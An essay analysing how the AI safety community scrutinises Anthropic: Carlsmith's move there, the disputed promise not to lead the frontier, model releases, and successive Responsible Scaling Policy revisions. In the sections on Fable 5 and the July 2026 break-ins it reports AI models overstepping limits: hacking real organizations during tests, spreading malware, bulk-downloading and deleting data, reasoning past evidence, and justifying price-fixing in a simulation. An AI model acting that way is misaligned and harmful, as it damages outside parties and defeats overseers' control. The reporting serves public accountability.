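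Being at the frontier gives Anthropic influence, but groups that train no frontier models have influence too. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic's warnings about AI escaping control are unusually credible because it leads the industry. Its staff can also study the most capable models directly. But METR's measurements shape how the whole industry talks about progress, and legislators take advice from people who have never built a model.

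The premise also gives no obvious point at which Anthropic should stop competing. If Anthropic matters only while it is at the frontier, then every advance by a rival becomes a reason for Anthropic to advance. Staying there takes more and more money, which means keeping investors happy. Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in a funding round in early 2025, about 28 times as much as in the 2021 round that Tallinn led. Carlsmith can imagine a time when Anthropic should drop out and turn to advocacy or to publishing its alignment research. It would then keep some credibility for a while, but its knowledge of the newest systems would soon go out of date.

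### Carlsmith's decision

Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that studied how soon and how badly advanced AI might go wrong. He then joined Anthropic to help write the constitution that describes how Claude should behave, and he still does this work, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*. He explained the move at length and devoted much of the explanation to reasons against it.

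He estimated at least a 10% chance that technology built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's future. He wrote that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of playing an important part in such a disaster, and that a wiser world would not let any company build superintelligence now. He still thought Anthropic was good for the world on balance, though with less confidence than he would like. He feels worse about today's industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he added that this comparison must account for what the company's staff would be doing instead.

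Carlsmith also considered the objection that Anthropic hires too many of the field's best people, which could lead to groupthink and make others less willing to criticize the company. He called this a real concern and accepted that he was adding to it. When an independent researcher joins Anthropic, there is one fewer potential critic outside the company, even if the researcher's opinions don't change.

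He negotiated terms for his writing before he started. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, and he may write freely about everything else if he makes clear that he speaks for himself and keeps the communications staff informed. If the job prevented him from writing as he wished, he would see that as a strong reason to leave. But he also said that he would not feel bound to defend Anthropic, or to speak out each time he disagreed with it. Not speaking out every time is an ordinary choice for an employee, but if hundreds of safety-minded hires made it, much of their disagreement with Anthropic would stay private.

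One reader said Carlsmith's essay read like a full justification for refusing the job and accused him of contorting his reasoning to accept it. Another thought he had simply weighed the arguments differently. At one point 16 readers had marked that they disagreed with the first comment and three that they agreed, but some of the 16 may have objected to its claim about his motives rather than its case against the company.

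### Telling belief from loyalty

People can sincerely believe that Anthropic is better than its rivals and still criticize its faults. In an online discussion, one safety writer scored AI companies by their effect on the world per dollar spent, giving an average company minus 100 and Anthropic minus 75. The writer thought that Anthropic makes competition worse, but that a superintelligence under its control would be slightly less likely to kill everyone. On those figures, Anthropic would do as much total harm as the average company if it spent a third more. The writer also saw a significant chance, though less than half, that Anthropic was the worst of them all, because its concern for safety might reassure people enough to prevent good regulation. Someone with these views could honestly criticize Anthropic a little less than OpenAI, but would still have many criticisms to make.

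Loyalty would produce a similar gap in scrutiny, so the size of the gap alone cannot show whether loyalty is the cause. The founders' departure from OpenAI cannot show this either. If the community became harsher toward OpenAI after 2020 and stayed gentle with Anthropic, its members may have been following their friends or the people they thought most careful, and these were largely the same people.

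Reactions to broken commitments better distinguish belief in the race to the top from loyalty to friends. The strategy works only if Anthropic keeps standards that others can copy, so a person who believes in it should be at least as upset when Anthropic lowers a standard as when a less trusted lab does. A loyal friend would look for an excuse. Some excuses are good, but an impartial person would accept the same ones from OpenAI.

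Comparing what people say in public with what they say anonymously or in private would also help. Sincere believers should say much the same in both settings, while people protecting a friendship or a job application should be harsher when nobody can identify them. A fair survey would need to promise anonymity, and it would need to ask about several labs because people are franker about every company in private.

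Career moves offer a further test, because a person's criticism can be compared before and after. Carlsmith made this unusually easy by recording his opinions of Anthropic just before he joined. If he later changes his mind, he can say what he learned there that changed it. If his views stay the same but he publishes less about the company's faults, the job is the likely cause, though not necessarily through loyalty, since he warned in advance that he would be busy and would hold confidential information. A fall in his criticism of Anthropic would therefore be stronger evidence of leniency if he were still writing freely about its rivals.

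## Frontier releases and the disputed promise not to lead

Anthropic's model releases are an early example of how the AI safety community reacts when the company appears to lower a standard. Before 2024, many people in the community thought Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier by releasing a model more capable than any its rivals had released. In March 2024 it released one that arguably was. Whether this broke a promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders had said and to whom.

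### What people say they were told

Evidence for the promise is documented if Anthropic's own words are in print or on a recording, second-hand if someone reports a private conversation, and inferred if people deduced the promise from the company's tone or behaviour.

The best evidence for the promise is second-hand. Dustin Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic in 2021, wrote online that Dario Amodei had left him believing in a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The comment later disappeared, but forum users had copied its wording. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, then said he had discussed the subject with Amodei at some length in late October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to release better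 ones first.

These two accounts agree on the substance but are not fully independent. Gwern spoke up only after Moskovitz had, about 16 months after the conversation, and he called what he took away an impression. A third account is weaker because it is secondhand. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate who published a long indictment of Anthropic in November 2025, reported that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, had come away with the same belief as Moskovitz about what Amodei meant.

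Evan Hubinger, by contrast, recalled that when he was trying to understand Anthropic's strategy before he joined, he never got the impression that it wouldn't advance the state of the art. He remembered a looser plan to think carefully about the timing of releases and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety.

None of the documented statements contains the promise, although several suggest restraint. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. It began offering Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Amodei said on one podcast that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" and that safety work needed models "reasonably close to state of the art". On another he took credit for not having caused the industry's acceleration around the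 start of 2023, but said Anthropic had then done a lot to stay on the frontier. Anthropic was far more ambitious in a leaked pitch to investors, where it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

Much of the community's belief in the promise was based on inference. Claude 2 was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, which was consistent with the supposed policy, but also with Anthropic being a smaller company that could not yet do better. Many people were surprised when Claude 3 appeared to break the pattern, but one forum user who had been closely involved in the community since before Anthropic existed had basically never heard of the promise until then.

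Amodei probably told some people in 2022 that Anthropic would avoid leading at the frontier, but there is no good evidence that he committed the company to this. He reportedly told an investor, an FTX executive and a well-connected writer. A community with fewer friends at the company might have insisted on a published commitment, which outsiders could have checked.

### Claude 3, March 2024

Anthropic said that Claude 3 set new industry benchmarks, and that its largest version, Opus, "outperforms its peers on most of the common evaluation benchmarks". It acknowledged in a footnote that a newer version of GPT-4 scored somewhat better than the one in the comparison. On GPQA, a set of science questions on which people with doctorates in the relevant field score 65 to 75%, Opus scored 50 to 59%, depending on how Anthropic ran the test. The company reported that Claude 3 had not reached the level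 of danger at which its policy required stricter safeguards. Zvi believed this, though he found the testing methods too vague.

Critics responded within days. One forum user argued that Anthropic had either overstated Claude 3's performance or, if the model did beat its peers, misled the people who expected restraint. Another argued that Amodei could not honestly have told investors that he wanted an insurmountable lead while telling Moskovitz that he would avoid one, and called lying about this "horribly unethical". Gwern thought that both statements could be true if Anthropic built a lead internally and kept its best model off the market. His critic doubted that investors would invest billions on those terms.

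Zvi wrote that week that it had become harder to present Anthropic as the "good guys". He thought the company had worked hard to give people a false impression, but he did not consider the release a flagrant breach. In his view, Anthropic would have held back somewhat more if it had been determined to set an ideal example. It was also unclear how much Claude 3 advanced the frontier. One forum user first denied that it did so substantially, then tried it for a day and decided that it did "at least a little".

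The critics' demands were much milder than their language. One asked Anthropic to say clearly whether it intended to push the frontier. Another, writing from the viewpoint of people who want a pause, wanted the company to call for a worldwide halt and warn politicians about job losses, but said it could do both while still competing. Gwern said he would probably stop sharing research ideas with Anthropic for a while, though it had little need for them. Zvi didn't ask for a delay or a withdrawal.

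Some people thought the release reduced the danger. *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a forum post from 2024, argued that a company with the only leading model can charge high prices, while several comparable companies must split investors' money. Splitting investment would slow the race only if Anthropic took money that would otherwise have gone to its rivals. One critic doubted that Anthropic had made it meaningfully harder for OpenAI to raise funds. Zvi worried that the release would push OpenAI to launch its next model sooner.

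After Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a forum user reported asking the company whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. According to the user, Anthropic said it had no such policy and believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead when it came out.

One forum writer has since provided unusually direct evidence of gentle scrutiny. At a happy hour with several Anthropic employees, the writer brought up Moskovitz's belief. Some employees said that restraint might once have been a general aim but was never a commitment. The group agreed that the misunderstanding was odd and moved on. About a year later, the writer called the matter "an extremely big deal" and expressed regret for having let it drop. The writer had held back in friendly company but did not mention any fear of losing a grant or a job.

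### From Claude Opus 4 to Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and called it the world's best coding model. The company applied the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of its RSP meant for more dangerous models. It described this as "precautionary and provisional" because it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for that tier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to synthesize something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

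*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, first published in the newsletter Obsolete, accused the company of releasing Opus 4 without first defining the next safety level, which it had promised in 2023 to do. If so, Anthropic should have delayed the model until it had written the definition. This was a firmer demand than any Zvi had made over Claude 3, and it was based on a public promise. One reader wondered whether the provisional wording meant that Anthropic had technically kept its word. The complaint was about the company's readiness for a dangerous model, not its lead over rivals.

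In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so powerful and potentially dangerous that it strictly limited the release. This came closer than any earlier launch to the policy Gwern had described, in which Anthropic builds the best model but keeps it off the general market. However, Anthropic limited the release to prevent misuse, whereas the supposed promise was meant to avoid provoking rivals. Announcing a model that rivals can't match may still provoke them.

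Amodei later listed the delay of Mythos among the costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety. Zvi agreed that these decisions had cost the company a lot, but thought that other considerations had forced several of them.

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous uses such as cyberattacks. It also reported that in a simulated business, the model had justified fixing prices after earlier calling the practice unethical. The Commerce Department clashed with Anthropic over the security of the Mythos and Fable models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. A release could now lead to disputes with the government as well as arguments on forums.

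### The break-ins disclosed in July 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security firm that built the test environments, had left them connected. The models were running without the safeguards Anthropic adds for the public.

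Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic began reviewing its past tests on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and suspended all cyber evaluations the same day. It notified the organizations on 27 July. Two had been unaware of the intrusions, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. O'Neill and Ghaffary's *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported that the earliest intrusion dated from April and that Anthropic had not noticed any of them at the time.

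Malicious software that Mythos 5 published ended up on 15 outside systems, and the model got into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. An internal research model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6, that had gone unnoticed since January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

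Anthropic was running these tests to help it judge models before release. It had relied on pre-release audits when it decided to release Mythos 5, and it has conceded that those audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. When it recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, the model would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautioned that these results may not predict what the models would do on the real internet.

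Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes closer monitoring, better-secured environments for training and testing, and requirements outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

### The letter to Congress

In its July report, Anthropic called the break-ins closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, mainly because the models had written in their reasoning that the internet they were using was simulated.

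Rep. Greg Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, and 21 other members of the House challenged this on 10 August. They pointed out that Anthropic's own research had found that a model's written reasoning often leaves out what drives its behaviour. They asked what other analysis the company had done, whether it knew of other incidents, and whether it would publish the logs.

Anthropic replied on 24 August. Casar (2026) wrote back on 2 September that the reply was insufficient because the company had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. He asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been only three incidents, a question the fourth break-in justified. He also asked whether it would hold back comparable training runs or deployments until METR finished its review.

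Anthropic also told Congress in writing that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Ethan Perez, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, said publicly that this statement was a mistake and did not reflect the company's best understanding. In its September assessment, Anthropic attributed the break-ins to two forms of misalignment. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their task recklessly. The company also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

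The sentence in the letter is defensible if read narrowly, because Anthropic's assessment found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they did. But a member of Congress reading that sentence would probably have concluded that the models had behaved properly and the test environment had failed, which Anthropic itself no longer believed by September.

People in AI safety criticized the letter sharply. One forum user said the company's account stayed within the bounds of fact but was "strained and maximally down-playing the situation". Another wrote that an agent that hacks accounts when someone misconfigures its environment is misaligned. The first critic suggested that either communications staff with no background in the subject had played down the risk by default, or Anthropic thought so highly of its own oversight that it saw little value in anyone else's.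 A third user argued that a purely self-interested company would naturally avoid admitting fault to the government, and that anyone who had expected better of Anthropic should revise their opinion. The critics also gave Perez credit for correcting the record.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI included the letter in his October list of complaints, noting that Anthropic had walked it back. Amodei replied that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes, and Zvi understood him to mean the letter was one of them. The most specific demands came from Casar, a politician outside the safety community, who gave Anthropic until 15 September to answer his questions in full.

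### The company's defence

Anthropic's defenders point out that nobody has produced a binding promise not to lead. Even one of its strongest critics in 2024 conceded that, as far as they knew, the company had never publicly said it would stay behind. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic broke a commitment, but a weaker answer to the charge that it misled people. The same critic thought Anthropic must have known that people believed it would stay behind, and had benefited from not correcting them, since engineers who worry about safety would rather join a lab that isn't racing. The critic was inferring that the company knew, but the inference is reasonable.

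Defenders also say that Anthropic changed its plan openly. The 2023 RSP set conditions about safeguards but didn't require Anthropic to stay behind its rivals. One forum writer guessed that the company intended until mid-2022 not to push the frontier, then changed course in late 2022 or early 2023, perhaps after ChatGPT. This roughly fits Gwern's account, since ChatGPT came out about a month after his conversation. But readers who already believed in the promise could take the RSP as rules for a company that would stay at or behind the frontier. Anthropic could have prevented this by stating that its earlier approach no longer applied.

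The last part of the defence is that safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. This is a reason to build such models, but not to sell them before rivals do. In 2022, for example, Anthropic trained Claude and kept it for research.

The case for leading the market depends more on money and influence. Amodei told Calvin in October 2026 that he had repeatedly learned that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company practising it is at the frontier. Calvin's list also includes a then-recent comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". If Amodei learned this from experience, he may well have believed something different in 2022, which makes Gwern's and Moskovitz's accounts more credible.

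### Whether criticism grew with the lead

Criticism of Anthropic became broader and more severe between 2024 and 2026, but criticism of it for leading its rivals did not. Claude 3 was only slightly better, if at all, than a model OpenAI had released a year earlier, yet it set off an angry dispute about the promise. Two years later Anthropic announced a model that it considered too dangerous for general release. Calvin's list of nine complaints covers the year in which Mythos and Fable appeared, but the release of neither model is on it. He objected instead to things that make a lead possible, such as $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research.

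Leniency could explain the change, but so could lowered expectations. After Claude 3, people who had believed in the promise had little reason to expect Anthropic to keep it, and had less to say each time it released a stronger model. One forum user advised readers in 2024 to treat any lab's commitment as a statement of its present intentions unless someone could sue or fine the company for breaking it. The break-ins and the letter to Congress also gave critics more serious things to write about. Samin still revived the old grievance 20 months after the Claude 3 launch, and Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 drew far wider attention to the race itself.

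When many people did call for a slower pace, they addressed the whole industry. Two days before Anthropic disclosed the break-ins, more than 1,100 staff at AI companies signed a petition urging the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development, O'Neill and Ghaffary reported. This demand is consistent with a belief that a careful lab should not stop alone, but also with a reluctance to single out friends.

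## Revisions of the Responsible Scaling Policy and the response to each

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a written document, unlike the disputed promise not to lead, and Anthropic logs its changes to it. The company issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Outsiders can therefore see what Anthropic promised, when it changed the wording and how the AI safety community responded.

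### How the policy worked

Anthropic built the RSP on if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, meaning an ability that would make it dangerous, Anthropic would need the safeguards listed in the policy before going further with that model. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), from ASL-2 for less capable models to the stricter ASL-3 and beyond. Anthropic (2026) has since explained that it deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away.

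If tests showed that a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. Filters on users' requests and Claude's answers had to block dangerous help, and security had to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If either wasn't ready, Anthropic had to wait. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

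That commitment did not depend on what rivals did, but Anthropic hoped the thresholds would influence others. When a model crossed one, the company planned to use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. It expected governments to be helping by the time it needed the most demanding safeguards.

These are the most important wording changes, with Anthropic's own terms in quotation marks. Most come from the log at the end of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the old pause commitment comes from the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

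| Version | Earlier wording | Later wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full testing after "three months" of improvements | Full testing after "six months" of improvements, or a fourfold rise in effective computing power | Weaker |
| 2.0, October 2024 | No threshold for AI research | A threshold for systems that "can significantly advance AI development" | Stronger |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic would define tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one | "reconsidering the whole list of Capability Thresholds whenever we upgrade our safeguards" | Weaker |
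| 2.2, May 2025 | Security need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Security need not stop "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" | Weaker |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep risks acceptable | On its industry-wide standards: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Much weaker |
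| 3.1, April 2026 | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities | Clearer |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to "all regular-clearance Anthropic staff" | Unredacted risk reports go to "at least 200 Anthropic employees" | Weaker |

### The first version and its early readers

Some early readers compared the policy with the framework OpenAI published soon afterwards. One forum user preferred Anthropic's and found its ASL-3 requirements reasonable. The user called it "a big deal" that Anthropic treated models used inside the company like those released to the public, whereas OpenAI had almost no protections for internal use.

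Others wanted Anthropic to go further. Amodei had presented such policies as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. One reader welcomed this but wished he had added that the world might need to pause frontier development for a long time if companies couldn't show their systems were safe.

*Asks for Anthropic*, a forum post written while ASL-4 was still undefined, made more detailed requests. It asked the company either to strengthen and clarify its ASL-3 safeguards or to define an ASL-4 that began soon after ASL-3 and required much more. The writer considered Anthropic the best frontier lab on safety and addressed the list to it because it was the most likely to listen. A list for any other lab would have included most of the same requests "plus lots more". Counting published demands would therefore wrongly suggest that the writer was most critical of Anthropic.

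Two and a half days later the writer added that the list was fine but that publishing it had wasted everyone's attention. The writer did not mention any pressure from Anthropic.

### October 2024: a looser second version

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it reported four lapses in its own compliance with version 1.0. It had finished its latest tests three days late. It had replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one domain, the tests could not establish that the model was a sixfold scale-up away from being dangerous, the margin the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk at most.

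Few companies publish a list of their own lapses, but Anthropic resolved two of the four by relaxing the rule it had missed. It doubled the testing interval, saying the shorter one had forced teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. It replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates because the science of testing could not yet support a precise figure. These reasons are plausible, and they also mean the company found its first rules hard to follow within a year and changed them.

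Version 2.0 loosened other rules too. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. It also stopped promising to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But it added the threshold for AI research and new reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards.

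Forum readers compared the two texts closely. One worried that the new wording let Amodei declare a model safe on his own authority. Another replied that he could only veto the responsible team's finding that a model was below the threshold. The critic thanked the other and withdrew the complaint. The critic also accepted that the old policy hadn't required Anthropic to specify its tests in advance. That may have conceded too much, since Anthropic contrasts its new approach with "prespecified evaluations" in its own log. The discussion was careful and well informed, and it was mainly about whether the text had become weaker, not about what Anthropic should do.

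SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades AI companies' risk management, was less forgiving. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, a brief online summary by learn-traeai, reports that SaferAI cut its score for the RSP from 2.2 to 1.9, which put it in the "weak" category. The summary links the cut to the 2026 rewrite, but its dating is unreliable, since it also says the rewrite introduced a research threshold that Anthropic was already applying two weeks earlier. The lower score may therefore be for the 2024 version.

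### 2025: two amendments before Claude Opus 4

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its threshold for AI research in two, one for automating the work of entry-level researchers and one for dramatically speeding up progress.

The same amendment ended the promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. The Obsolete article accused Anthropic of breaking this promise two months later, when it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having defined ASL-4. The promise was no longer in force by then, but Anthropic had withdrawn it inconspicuously. It noted the withdrawal in the log inside the policy document, giving the reason that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. The summary on its website calls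 the amendment a set of "minor updates" and omits the withdrawal, so readers who relied on the website would have thought that the old promise stood.

The May amendment, made just before Opus 4, narrowed the range of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Until then, Anthropic had exempted itself only from stopping the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The amendment extended the exemption to any sophisticated insider, such as a skilled engineer acting alone, and any insider working for a state.

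Anthropic argued that this made little difference to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. On weapons, it mainly feared that large numbers of people would get an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft by one of a few employees. On AI research, it feared that models would sabotage work inside the company, which could happen without any theft.

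This argument about risk is reasonable, but it does not resolve the obvious suspicion about timing. A company that narrows a standard just before it has to meet it should say whether it could have met the old one. If it could, it gave up a stronger promise for little benefit. If it couldn't, the amendment allowed a launch that the 2023 policy would have required it to delay.

Some Anthropic staff took the policy very seriously. The employee who had written down what would make him resign included a severe or wilful violation of the RSP, or misleading the public about it. Another participant in that discussion replied that the public, and perhaps even more so Anthropic's employees, had at times been "misled about the RSP somewhat". That is mild wording for an accusation that a company misinformed its own staff about its main safety rules.

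### February 2026: the end of the pause commitment

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the policy's whole structure. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The industry standards are demanding. For example, a developer whose AI could automate its research should be able to show that even its own chief executive could not misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it will advocate these standards but cannot promise to follow them if other developers do not.

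The revised policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

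People worry most about a situation between these, in which Anthropic and a rival are both about to build models that can replace their research staff and neither can show that its model is under control. The old policy required Anthropic to stop, but the new one allows it to continue. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision if it rests largely on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway.

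In return, Anthropic now requires itself to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the danger from its models and explains why the benefits justify it. It must also maintain a public roadmap of safety goals. It describes these goals as "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress on them.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and stronger models arrived before it finished. Second, politics had moved against regulation, so the evidence was not producing the government action Anthropic had expected. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels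 alone. For example, Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

These reasons rest on a collective action argument that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

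Karnofsky took significant responsibility for the rewrite and wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. Although he thought many people saw it as sad but necessary, he was "affirmatively excited about the new RSP" because he believed some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work and would distort it more as models improved. He did not think either version could keep risks low while it remained voluntary. He wrote that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but conceded that it was easy to think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast" and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

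The collective-action argument is strong, but by Anthropic's own account the situation it describes had not yet arisen. The company gave up the commitment before keeping it required any sacrifice. Its defenders can answer that this was more honest than waiting until the rule required a pause and rewriting it then. Anthropic also said that it could have defined ASL-4 so loosely that compliance was easy, but rejected this because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. However, Anthropic could have written in 2023 that it would pause on condition that its competitors accepted similar rules, and it would then have received less credit for restraint.

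Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise, and dropped it less than two weeks after closing a funding round that valued the company at $380 billion. The writer considers Kaplan's reasoning sound and says outsiders cannot know whether money caused the change. The writer's main worry is that the safest commitment in the field was dropped once it became a disadvantage. If both the reasoning and the worry are right, the revision is better evidence against voluntary rules in general than against Anthropic's sincerity.

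#### What safety people said

This change was easy to find in news coverage. Two days after the release, gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026) noted that TIME had reported it under the headline "Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge". By then, Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* had told general readers that the company had weakened one of its "cornerstone safety pledges". Transformer covered the rewrite that month under the title "The end of voluntary pauses".

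Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever had the slightest faith in the policy. He asked only that readers stop being surprised each time his cynicism proved right. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted the remark, and one of its readers replied that they would love to give Yudkowsky credit but first needed to see where he had called the policy empty in advance. The request was fair, because critics who claim to have predicted a broken promise should be able to point to the prediction.

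Zvi thought Anthropic was abandoning its experiment in voluntary self-government, and called this "quite the gut punch" even though the company had technically reserved the right to do it. But he also thought a company that paused because of an old promise would look as if it had sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold others back. This supports Karnofsky's doubts about what a lone pause would achieve. In a companion post on the new text, Zvi concluded that Anthropic could change the policy at any time and that "the central principle is trust".

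Users of the forum where Karnofsky's explanation appeared argued about whether Anthropic had broken its word. One insisted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change was massive, because the old text had stated the conditions for a pause very clearly and had presented the commitment as unconditional. Another critic thought the old text had never made clear the real condition, which was "whether Anthropic leadership actually thinks it's a good idea to pause". Both were angry, but their complaints imply different remedies. If the promise was real, Anthropic should restore it, but if it only ever stated its leaders' intentions, restoring the words would achieve little and critics should ask for a law.

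One participant who had earlier set out the reasoning behind such policies agreed that people should now expect less of them. That reasoning had depended on governments turning the policies into regulation, which had become extremely unlikely, so version 3.0 relied on transparency instead. An essay on an effective altruism forum goes further, arguing that companies will discard such policies as soon as they become inconvenient and recommending legislation that does not start from the companies' own rules.

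In another thread, a critic said that Anthropic's leaders had already shown bad integrity, and a defender answered that updating a policy and violating it are "completely different actions". The defender then listed examples of serious violations, such as relying on rivals' risks without the approval of the board and the Trust, or knowingly publishing a misleading Risk Report. Future critics can hold the company to this list. But the policy still has a weakness, because Anthropic can avoid violating a rule by amending it first.

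### The Pentagon dispute

While people in AI safety were still absorbing the rewritten policy, Anthropic was in a public fight with the Defense Department over its limits on military uses of Claude. According to Dubach, the case led to a federal injunction in March 2026. Within weeks, Anthropic had loosened one of its own rules and defended others against the government, despite considerable harm to itself.

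There are signs that the dispute drew attention away from the new RSP. Zvi published his assessment about five weeks after the RSP's release, but when Anthropic's draft bill leaked later that year, he responded the next day. The dispute was urgent and had a court deadline, while a review of the RSP could wait. But the RSP was also long, and he wrote two detailed posts on it, which may explain some of the delay.

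It is harder to establish whether the dispute also won Anthropic sympathy. Amodei has certainly used it to seek sympathy. Calvin's October complaints included the rewrite, and Amodei answered him with a list of costly decisions that included the clash with the Pentagon. Defying the government doesn't show that a company can do without a written pause rule, because refusing a customer's demands is different from delaying a product while rivals release theirs, though a supporter could reasonably conclude otherwise. A critic's admission of holding back in February to avoid helping the government's case would be strong evidence of softened criticism, but the sharp reactions that month suggest that many people did not hold back.

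### Amendments from April to July 2026

On 2 April Anthropic said that readers of version 3.0 had pointed out two unclear passages, and it rewrote both. The first revision defined what it means for AI to double the pace of progress. The second confirmed that the company could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. The current text says that Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause, which restores the idea of pausing but not the obligation to do so.

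Version 3.2, later that month, strengthened the policy by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In May Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The March 2025 threshold applied to models that could "substantially uplift" a state's weapons program. The new one applies to models that can "functionally substitute for" scarce experts, so that a well-funded team would not need to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model could help such a team a great deal without replacing the specialist, so the new threshold looks harder to meet, although it also covers groups smaller than a state.

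The July amendment concerns the meaning of "highly capable", Anthropic's term for models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. This matters because both duties to delay and the main requirement for outside review depend on the term. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI probably helped to double the pace of progress.

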